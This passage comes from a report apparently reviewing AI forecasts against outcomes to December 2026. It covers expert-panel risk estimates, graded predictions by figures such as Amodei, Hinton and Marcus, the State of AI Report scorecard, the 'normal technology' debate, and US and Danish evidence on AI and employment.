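| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

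Of the experts, 58% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. These answers are closer to opinions than to forecasts, because the question includes no measure of a good decision or a meaningful relationship. The superforecasters were less worried about relationships than either the experts or the public, so worry about AI does not simply fall as knowledge of it increases.

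### Health, crime and catastrophe

Waves 9 and 10, which ran from May to July 2026, covered risks and benefits. For many questions, the panelists made one forecast assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

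| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | | 0.08% | 1% |
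| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | | 2% | 10% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than one in ten people worldwide within five years. Without any assumption about the pace of AI progress, they put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

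Estimates of small probabilities like these depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier survey, the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and got a median of 5%. When it asked for the answer as "1 in X" and listed, for comparison, the odds of events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The panel's risk figures may be useful for comparing slow with rapid progress, since the wording is the same for both, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

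The panel's forecast for smaller disasters is easier to test. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

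The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order didn't count as restricting an initial release. The experts also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

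The panelists expected happiness to change very little. On a scale from 0 to 10, people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 on average in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, even with rapid AI progress. The financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic barely moved this average, so predicting no change has worked well in the past. But the same panelists think that rapid progress could add ten years to American lives compared with slow progress, and neither of those earlier events changed lifespans nearly that much.

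Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI well may not be good at forecasting society. The example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, before writing AI 2027. It correctly described chatbots that turn into agents, and it put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but most of its predictions about politics and culture failed. Computing power can be forecast by extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but elections have no similar trend to extend. One scenario is not much evidence, though the AI Digest's respondents had a similar record.

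### Todd's comparison of forecaster groups

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. In Todd's judgment, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

Todd's own forecasts were better than most but still too low. Todd made five formal forecasts. Three of the results fell within the stated range, and the other two were far above it. One mistake was to think about scores in percentage points, which made early gains look too small. Todd says forecasts made at the end of 2025, after correcting this, were more accurate.

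The comparison has several weaknesses. Todd chose the questions, and most of them concern benchmark scores and revenue, which both rose unusually fast. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on the economy as a whole by now, and there have been none, so the cautious groups would do well in a ranking based on questions about the economy. Someone choosing past forecasts to score is also more likely to remember a benchmark that AI suddenly mastered than one on which little changed.

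Eighteen months is also a short time, and a single burst of progress lifted most of the results. If it had come a year later, the same cautious forecasts would have looked sensible. The groups also didn't all answer the same questions at the same time. The AI researchers who forecast a solution to a famous mathematics problem for about 2054 answered in December 2024, whereas many of the panel's forecasts date from after the middle of 2025.

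Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, but that judgment rests on grading by the scenario's own writers, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. AI 2027 also looks more accurate than it should because its scenario of the most likely course of events is compared with other people's medians.

Which group expects faster progress has also changed. On most of the panel's early questions, superforecasters expected about as much progress as the experts or slightly less. By spring 2026, they expected longer time horizons than the experts did, and earlier dates for the eight-hour horizon and AGI. They had also raised their estimate of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts had.

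## Public predictions by company leaders and by sceptics

The AI forecasts that most people hear come from interviews and posts by company leaders and their critics. These forecasters rarely specify what would count as being right, so anyone scoring a forecast has to go back to its exact words. The table lists eight well-known examples and their outcomes by December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
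|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | True of some scans; the number of radiologists grew | Timing on ability, direction on jobs |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Text will never teach a model that an object moves with the table it sits on | None | Models could answer this by 2023 | Direction |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | None | Fast progress continued | Direction |
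| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Not by then | Timing, so far |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Common in programming by mid-2026 | Timing, at most |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Close at Anthropic, far off elsewhere | Timing |
| Schmidt, July 2025 | AI will solve important open problems in mathematics | Unclear | Happened in 2026 | None in direction |
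| Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast | "Pure fantasy" | None | Happened in 2026 | Direction |

### Predictions of fast progress

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

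That headcount is relevant to Hinton's advice but not to his claim about what machines could do. He was partly right about the machines, since in 2020 a Google system beat six radiologists in a test on mammograms. But he assumed that AI able to read scans would replace radiologists, and reading scans is only part of their job. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an August 2026 magazine article that found AI had changed radiologists' work without replacing them. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

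On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't specify whose code he meant, and he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

Several sources give figures for AI's share of code, but they measure different things. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) collects early estimates, including one Amodei gave in September 2025. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Google's figures, and *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's. The toolmaker JetBrains surveyed over 15,000 developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), and *AI-Generated Code Hits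 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) gives the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in about 2,000 code repositories.

| Code | Date | Share from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by American contributors to GitHub | End of 2024 | 29% to 30% |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | "70, 80, 90 percent" |
| Google, new code | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
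| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Anthropic, production code | June 2026 | 80% |
| Developers in the JetBrains survey | May to July 2026 | 47% |
| Proposed changes with traceable AI use | April to June 2026 | 17.2% |

The last figure is probably too low, because much AI use leaves no trace, and the survey relies on developers' own estimates. But the industry was clearly far below 90% by September 2025. Google's share rose by 1.1 in log-odds in about six months, and going from 75% to 90% requires another 1.1. At that pace Google would reach 90% around October 2026, about a year late.

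Amodei defended the prediction in early 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but Anthropic later gave a figure of 80%, so the answer seems to depend on how one counts. He also called it "a very weak criterion", because AI could write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and could do 90% of today's tasks without reducing demand for engineers by 90%. Many people had taken his prediction about lines of code to mean that demand for engineers would fall by 90%.

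Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too, although strictly no outcome could have refuted a claim about what "may" happen. The verdict seems harsh for programming. JetBrains (2026) found that by mid-2026, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily, so many must have started in 2025 or soon after. Agents have had more trouble replacing whole teams. *The Wire* cites a report that Meta had planned to cut some teams by 60% as it moved work to agents, then dropped the plan.

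Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Musk had simply moved the date back. The new claim is narrower, since it leaves out physical work, but Marcus is right that the date moved. Musk made the two statements 28 months apart, and the predicted wait fell only from 20 months to 16.

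Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did better. Todd names him as one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics, but doesn't give a deadline for the forecast. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 support Schmidt's forecast. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists more results from ten days in November, including proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty.

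Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. The extrapolation for Google's code nearly fits this rule, as it gives a date about 19 months after Amodei spoke. The rule would have been much less useful for Hinton's claim about radiologists, because his error was about what would happen to the job.

### Predictions that a limit was near

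In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn from text that when you push a table, the object on top moves with it. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. GPT-4 could answer such questions about a year later, though LeCun may still be right that language models understand the physical world poorly.

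Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* two months after LeCun's remark and eight months before ChatGPT. He argued that making networks larger would not be enough to make them reliable, and that they needed to be combined with older, rule-based methods. He can fairly point out that today's systems use proof checkers and other conventional software, and that they still make things up. But a reader who took the title as a forecast would have expected much less progress than there was.

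His dismissal of Schmidt's forecast has no such defence. After OpenAI released its results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had not disclosed its method or its failure rate. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or worked only where a computer can check the answers. That is a good scientific question, but it is separate from whether AI would solve the problems.

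The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He is tired of critics who now respond to each such result by saying that nobody had doubted AI could do it and naming a new feat that would change their minds.

Marcus has also made a prediction that can be scored. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, such as writing books worthy of a Pulitzer prize. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". That looks too low, because one challenge is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and AI now does this for some very long proofs. Most of the others still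 look unsolved, so he may win.

Sceptics have done better on robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and, unusually for a public figure, he has graded them every year since, as in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025).

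### The State of AI Report's scorecard

The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, has the longest public record of this kind. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. The report has graded 69 predictions since 2018. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed on some condition, and the overall success rate depends on how much credit partials get.

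| Predictions from | Hits | Partials | Misses | No credit for partials | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The predictions from 2025 did worse than those of any other year if predictions graded partly correct get no credit, and better than average if they get full credit. One of the five graded partly correct said that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that opposition did become a campaign issue, but the report came out in October, before the November vote. The grade therefore depends partly on when the report was published.

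Benaich's hit rate of 48% can't show whether he is a good forecaster, because he doesn't attach probabilities to his predictions. It would be excellent if the events had looked 20% likely beforehand, but poor if they had looked 80% likely. His scores by subject are more informative. For predictions up to 2024, with half credit for partly correct ones, he scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment.

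Most of the events he wrongly predicted did happen, but later than he expected. In 2023, for example, he predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. His worst recent miss was a sceptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline.

Benaich's boldest prediction, "AGI 2027", closes the 2026 edition and comes with no criteria for judging it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a strict definition. Benaich could therefore count a system as AGI in 2027 that doesn't meet the panel's definition.

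### Why grades of public figures mislead

Collections of failed predictions are a poor guide to anyone's accuracy. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists one miss each for 29 people, from 1950 to 2025, so someone who got nineteen predictions right and one wrong would qualify. The list does show which errors are common. In the last ten years, the people on it were seldom wrong about the direction of change, but they usually set too short a deadline or claimed too much.

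AI Forecast Ledger includes successes but chooses "the loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It credits this forecast to Yudkowsky, who had a bet on it with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. But Yudkowsky had only said the chance was above 16%, while Christiano said it was below 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer, but he hadn't predicted that AI would win gold.

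Optimists and sceptics also run different risks of being proved wrong. A prediction that AI will do something by the end of 2025 is wrong if AI hasn't done it by then, whereas a claim that AI will never do it can be disproved only if AI succeeds, and can never be confirmed. Optimists who set short deadlines therefore fail visibly more often than sceptics who give no date.

Financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Marcus argues that Musk's predictions serve to raise share prices, and Benaich discloses in *State of AI Report* that his firm invests in AI companies. Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, such as how much of their company's code AI writes. Critics have reputations to protect, and a sceptic with a large audience may find it hard to admit that AI has improved.

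### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general explanation for why AI's effects come later than its abilities. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use them, and organisations change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't make the later steps equally fast. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities but called this gradual change their median outcome.

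In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They want people to ask how trials could become faster rather than treat the delay as the end of the discussion. The emphasis has shifted since 2025, when Kapoor and Narayanan argued that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies. *The missing quadrant* says that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change".

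If they are right, AI's effects should lag well behind its abilities. Adoption should be fastest where one person can start using a tool without asking a lawyer or reorganising a department, and national statistics should change slowly even after a breakthrough.

GDP and employment statistics so far fit the "normal technology" view, but this is weak evidence for it, because most people who expect AGI soon didn't expect large effects on GDP or employment by now either. If the absence of such effects had a 95% chance under the "normal technology" view and an 85% chance under a view that expects faster change, the evidence would favour the first by only about 1.1 to 1.

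Programmers could be expected to adopt agents first, since they can install them themselves, but 90% weekly use and revenue above most forecasts are evidence against the view that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did. In the interview with Patel, Amodei proposed a middle position, in which AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies but not instantly. Large companies adopt Anthropic's coding agent months later than start-ups do, because they have to go through legal checks and change their security settings.

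Patel replied that people use slow adoption as an excuse for what the models can't do. Patel argued that companies hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky, and that an AI could read all of a company's documents in minutes. On this view, the effects could come quickly once the models are good enough, while Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect a long delay.

AI's progress in mathematics doesn't directly contradict "AI as Normal Technology", because it is an improvement in AI's abilities, the first step, and companies don't have to reorganise to use a proof. It does refute the prediction that AI's abilities would improve slowly, which some readers may have taken "normal" to mean. Kapoor and colleagues reply that there is a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks.

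Their main evidence is a July 2026 experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When the agents reviewed their own work and found faults, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

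Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge these limitations, and that their known position could have influenced the study. One reader noted that some failures, such as the unspent budget, may come from the software that ran the agents rather than from the models.

If the gap persists, it would limit how much AI can speed up research. If half of the work is easy to verify and AI makes that half 100 times as fast but the other half no faster, the whole becomes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 1.98 times as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is compatible with the view of Kapoor and colleagues, but a much larger speed-up would be hard to explain unless AI had also improved at open-ended work. Amodei agrees that he is least certain about such work, though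 he says that training on checkable tasks already improves models at other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models.

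## Predicted job losses and the employment record to December 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) gives his timeframe as one to five years, though many people remember it as five. The one-year mark passed in May 2026.

Other organisations have published less dramatic forecasts. The World Economic Forum asked more than 1,000 large employers about their plans for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in every occupation ten years ahead. The consultancy McKinsey asks companies each year how they expect AI to change their headcount. In September 2026 its research arm published a longer-term forecast, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how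 many Americans may have to change occupation.

| Forecast | Made in | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| World Economic Forum: 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created worldwide | January 2025 | 2030 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: 3.1% more jobs in the US | August 2025 | 2034 |
| McKinsey's respondents: 32% expect AI to cut headcount | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
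| Ramírez and colleagues: 11 million US workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need a new occupation | September 2026 | About 2036 |

Only the forecast by McKinsey's respondents has fully resolved. The World Economic Forum's forecast will be hard to score even in 2030, because official statistics mostly show the net change in jobs rather than how many were lost and how many were created. The Forum also attributed most of the 92 million losses it predicted to causes other than AI, such as ageing populations and trade disputes. It attributed 9 million losses and 11 million new jobs to AI and information processing.

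The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the economy will be close to full employment in the target year. Its projections therefore can't predict mass unemployment, though they can be right or wrong about which occupations grow.

### What employers expected for 2026

In mid-2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 14% reported a reduction a year later, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

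The percentages are shares of survey respondents, so they don't show how many jobs disappeared, or whether the 14% were the same people who had expected cuts. The 14% could also be too high or too low, because a manager may blame AI for cuts the company would have made anyway, or report "no change" when the company would have hired fifty people without AI. Still, the gap is large, and the forecasters knew their own companies' plans. They seem to have overestimated how quickly those plans would reduce staff.

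### Unemployment at 4%

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far below the 10% in Amodei's forecast. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* mentions interest rates and inflation as the pressures on hiring.

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. The rate would leave out anyone who had given up looking because of AI. But even counting all 1 million as unemployed would raise it only to about 4.6%, because the labour force is about 170 million people.

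Most of them probably left for other reasons, such as retirement. About as many people now leave the country as arrive, which also means the economy needs fewer new jobs than it used to. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said that the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising, though a few years ago it would have looked like the start of a recession.

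### Young workers in exposed occupations

A national average can hide a large change in a small group. The best-known evidence of such a change comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

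Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13%, and a later version reported 16%. Those figures were calculated differently, with an adjustment for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so they are not directly comparable with the current 19%. On the current measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

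Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. They also did not find that employers had cut basic pay in exposed jobs. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis, which similarly found that employment in highly exposed sectors lagged behind the rest of the economy but wages did not fall.

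Some results suggest that AI is involved in the fall in young workers' employment. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. An occupation where this use was one standard deviation more common had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Where Claude mostly helps, employment was flat or rising. High interest rates, for example, wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

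Other results are reasons for caution. Employment in more exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, although by November 2022 it was roughly back where it had started. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample contains few small firms and no firms that closed during the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

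### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure scores show where AI could be useful but not which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard collected data on actual use by working with Denmark's statistics office to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

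Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at workplaces that adopted chatbots with the change at workplaces that didn't. Suppose junior employment falls from 100 to 94 at the adopters. If it falls by the same amount at the others, the estimated effect of adoption is zero, and something that affected both kinds of workplace probably caused the fall. If it stays at 100 at the others, the estimated effect is a loss of six jobs.

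The Danish results resemble the first case. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark as it did in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs or hire fewer young workers than other workplaces did. Using a chatbot also had no measurable effect on a worker's earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Yet at workplaces that provided a chatbot, training and encouragement, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

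This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then need fewer juniors. It doesn't rule out other effects of AI. A firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI soon, or because a rival that already uses AI is taking its customers, and in both cases the comparison group would shrink too. The data also end in December 2024, when few companies had agents that could finish a long task without help. The American gap has widened since then, and nobody has published a comparison of this quality for 2025 or 2026.

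### The mix of occupations

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab looked for effects of AI across the whole labour market. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people working in highly exposed occupations should fall, and a growing share of the unemployed should come from those occupations. Neither happened in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it had after computers or the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

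Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* acknowledges that its method would detect a large effect on jobs but could miss a small one. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is therefore about 1% of all jobs (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.19). The Yale study could miss an effect of that size, so it and the ADP study can both be right.

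### Why missing hires are hard to see

A laid-off worker loses a job on a particular day and may claim unemployment benefit, and a large layoff usually makes the news. A company's decision not to fill a position is harder to detect because no individual loses a job that statisticians can count.

Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, 20 leave each year, and it normally hires 22. If it hires only 17, it ends the year with 97 junior employees instead of 102. Headcount has fallen by three without any layoffs, but there are five fewer jobs than there would have been. Only someone who knows that the firm would have hired 22 can see the full loss.

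Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this pattern in payroll data. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into AI-exposed jobs, not because those workers left or lost their jobs more often than before. However, the study cites tentative evidence that layoffs have risen among AI-exposed graduates in California.

People who don't get hired in their field may not show up as unemployed either, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, examined new graduates whose degrees lead to AI-exposed work. In the most exposed group, the share who initially found work fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

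Counting job advertisements has its own problem, because AI makes it cheap to post vacancies that an employer has little intention of filling.

Researchers therefore have to estimate how many jobs there would have been, and the estimate depends on the trend they choose. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and the group RAISE US extended the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that this trend would give 33.4 million white-collar jobs today. The actual number is 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

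*Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, gives an estimate twice as large. It counts employment in finance, information, and professional and business services, and extends the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in these industries grew by 1.9% a year. By early 2026 their employment was about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that trend. The two estimates cover different groups of workers, but the choice of years also matters, because the period from 2005 includes the financial crisis and Levanon's contains no recession. If Levanon's trend had been 1.4% a year, the gap would be about 1.1 million jobs smaller.

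Both estimates also assume that the supply of workers would have kept growing as before. With net immigration close to zero, some of the shortfall in jobs would have occurred even without ChatGPT.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

The effect of AI on jobs is hard to separate from other economic changes that began around the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates steeply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring boom. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that core white-collar employment peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Employers could not have reorganised around a chatbot that quickly, so something else must have caused the first part of the decline.

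One way to test a rival explanation is to compare occupations that it would affect equally. If high interest rates caused the fall because AI-exposed occupations are in industries that depend on borrowing, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs should be smaller among occupations equally sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations this way. The table shows how much less employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

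| Compared among occupations with similar... | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Amount of work from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. It has also continued to widen long after rates peaked.

Education explains about half of the gap. After all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to one of 3 points in the opposite direction, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. This is the most serious weakness in the case that AI caused the gap. The market for graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may do the kind of work that people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure. A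 similar gap among jobs that need no degree favours the second explanation.

A general shortage of openings hurts young people most, because they are looking for a first job. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* names the low rate of hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Hiring has slowed for every age group since 2022. This slowdown can explain why young people are struggling, but it doesn't easily explain why those in occupations exposed to AI are struggling more.

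Levanon argues that over-hiring was not the main cause. White-collar employment had only returned to its old trend by late 2022, so overall there was no excess to correct, and any correction should have ended by now. The information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for only 246,000 of the 3 million missing jobs, but this figure may miss many tech jobs because official statistics place many software and IT companies under professional services. The ADP result is better evidence against over-hiring, since the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

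Output in the white-collar sectors kept growing while employment fell. Weak demand alone should have hurt output too. One would expect AI to let fewer people produce more, but offshoring could have the same effect if companies move the work of their American staff abroad.

Worldwide call-centre employment can help distinguish automation from offshoring. Offshoring moves jobs between countries, so it shouldn't reduce the total much, whereas automation should. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts the total 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

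Yet the industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of its main centres. Outsourcing firms there employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes overseas call-centre employment as "still skyrocketing" and quotes an economist who thinks AI is helping the industry expand.

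These reports are consistent with a falling world total if call centres in rich countries are losing more jobs than poorer countries are gaining. The Philippine figure also includes IT and other office work. If Revelio's total is right, offshoring alone can't explain the decline. But Revelio's data come largely from online profiles and may miss many workers in poorer countries.

### What the forecasts for 2030 would require

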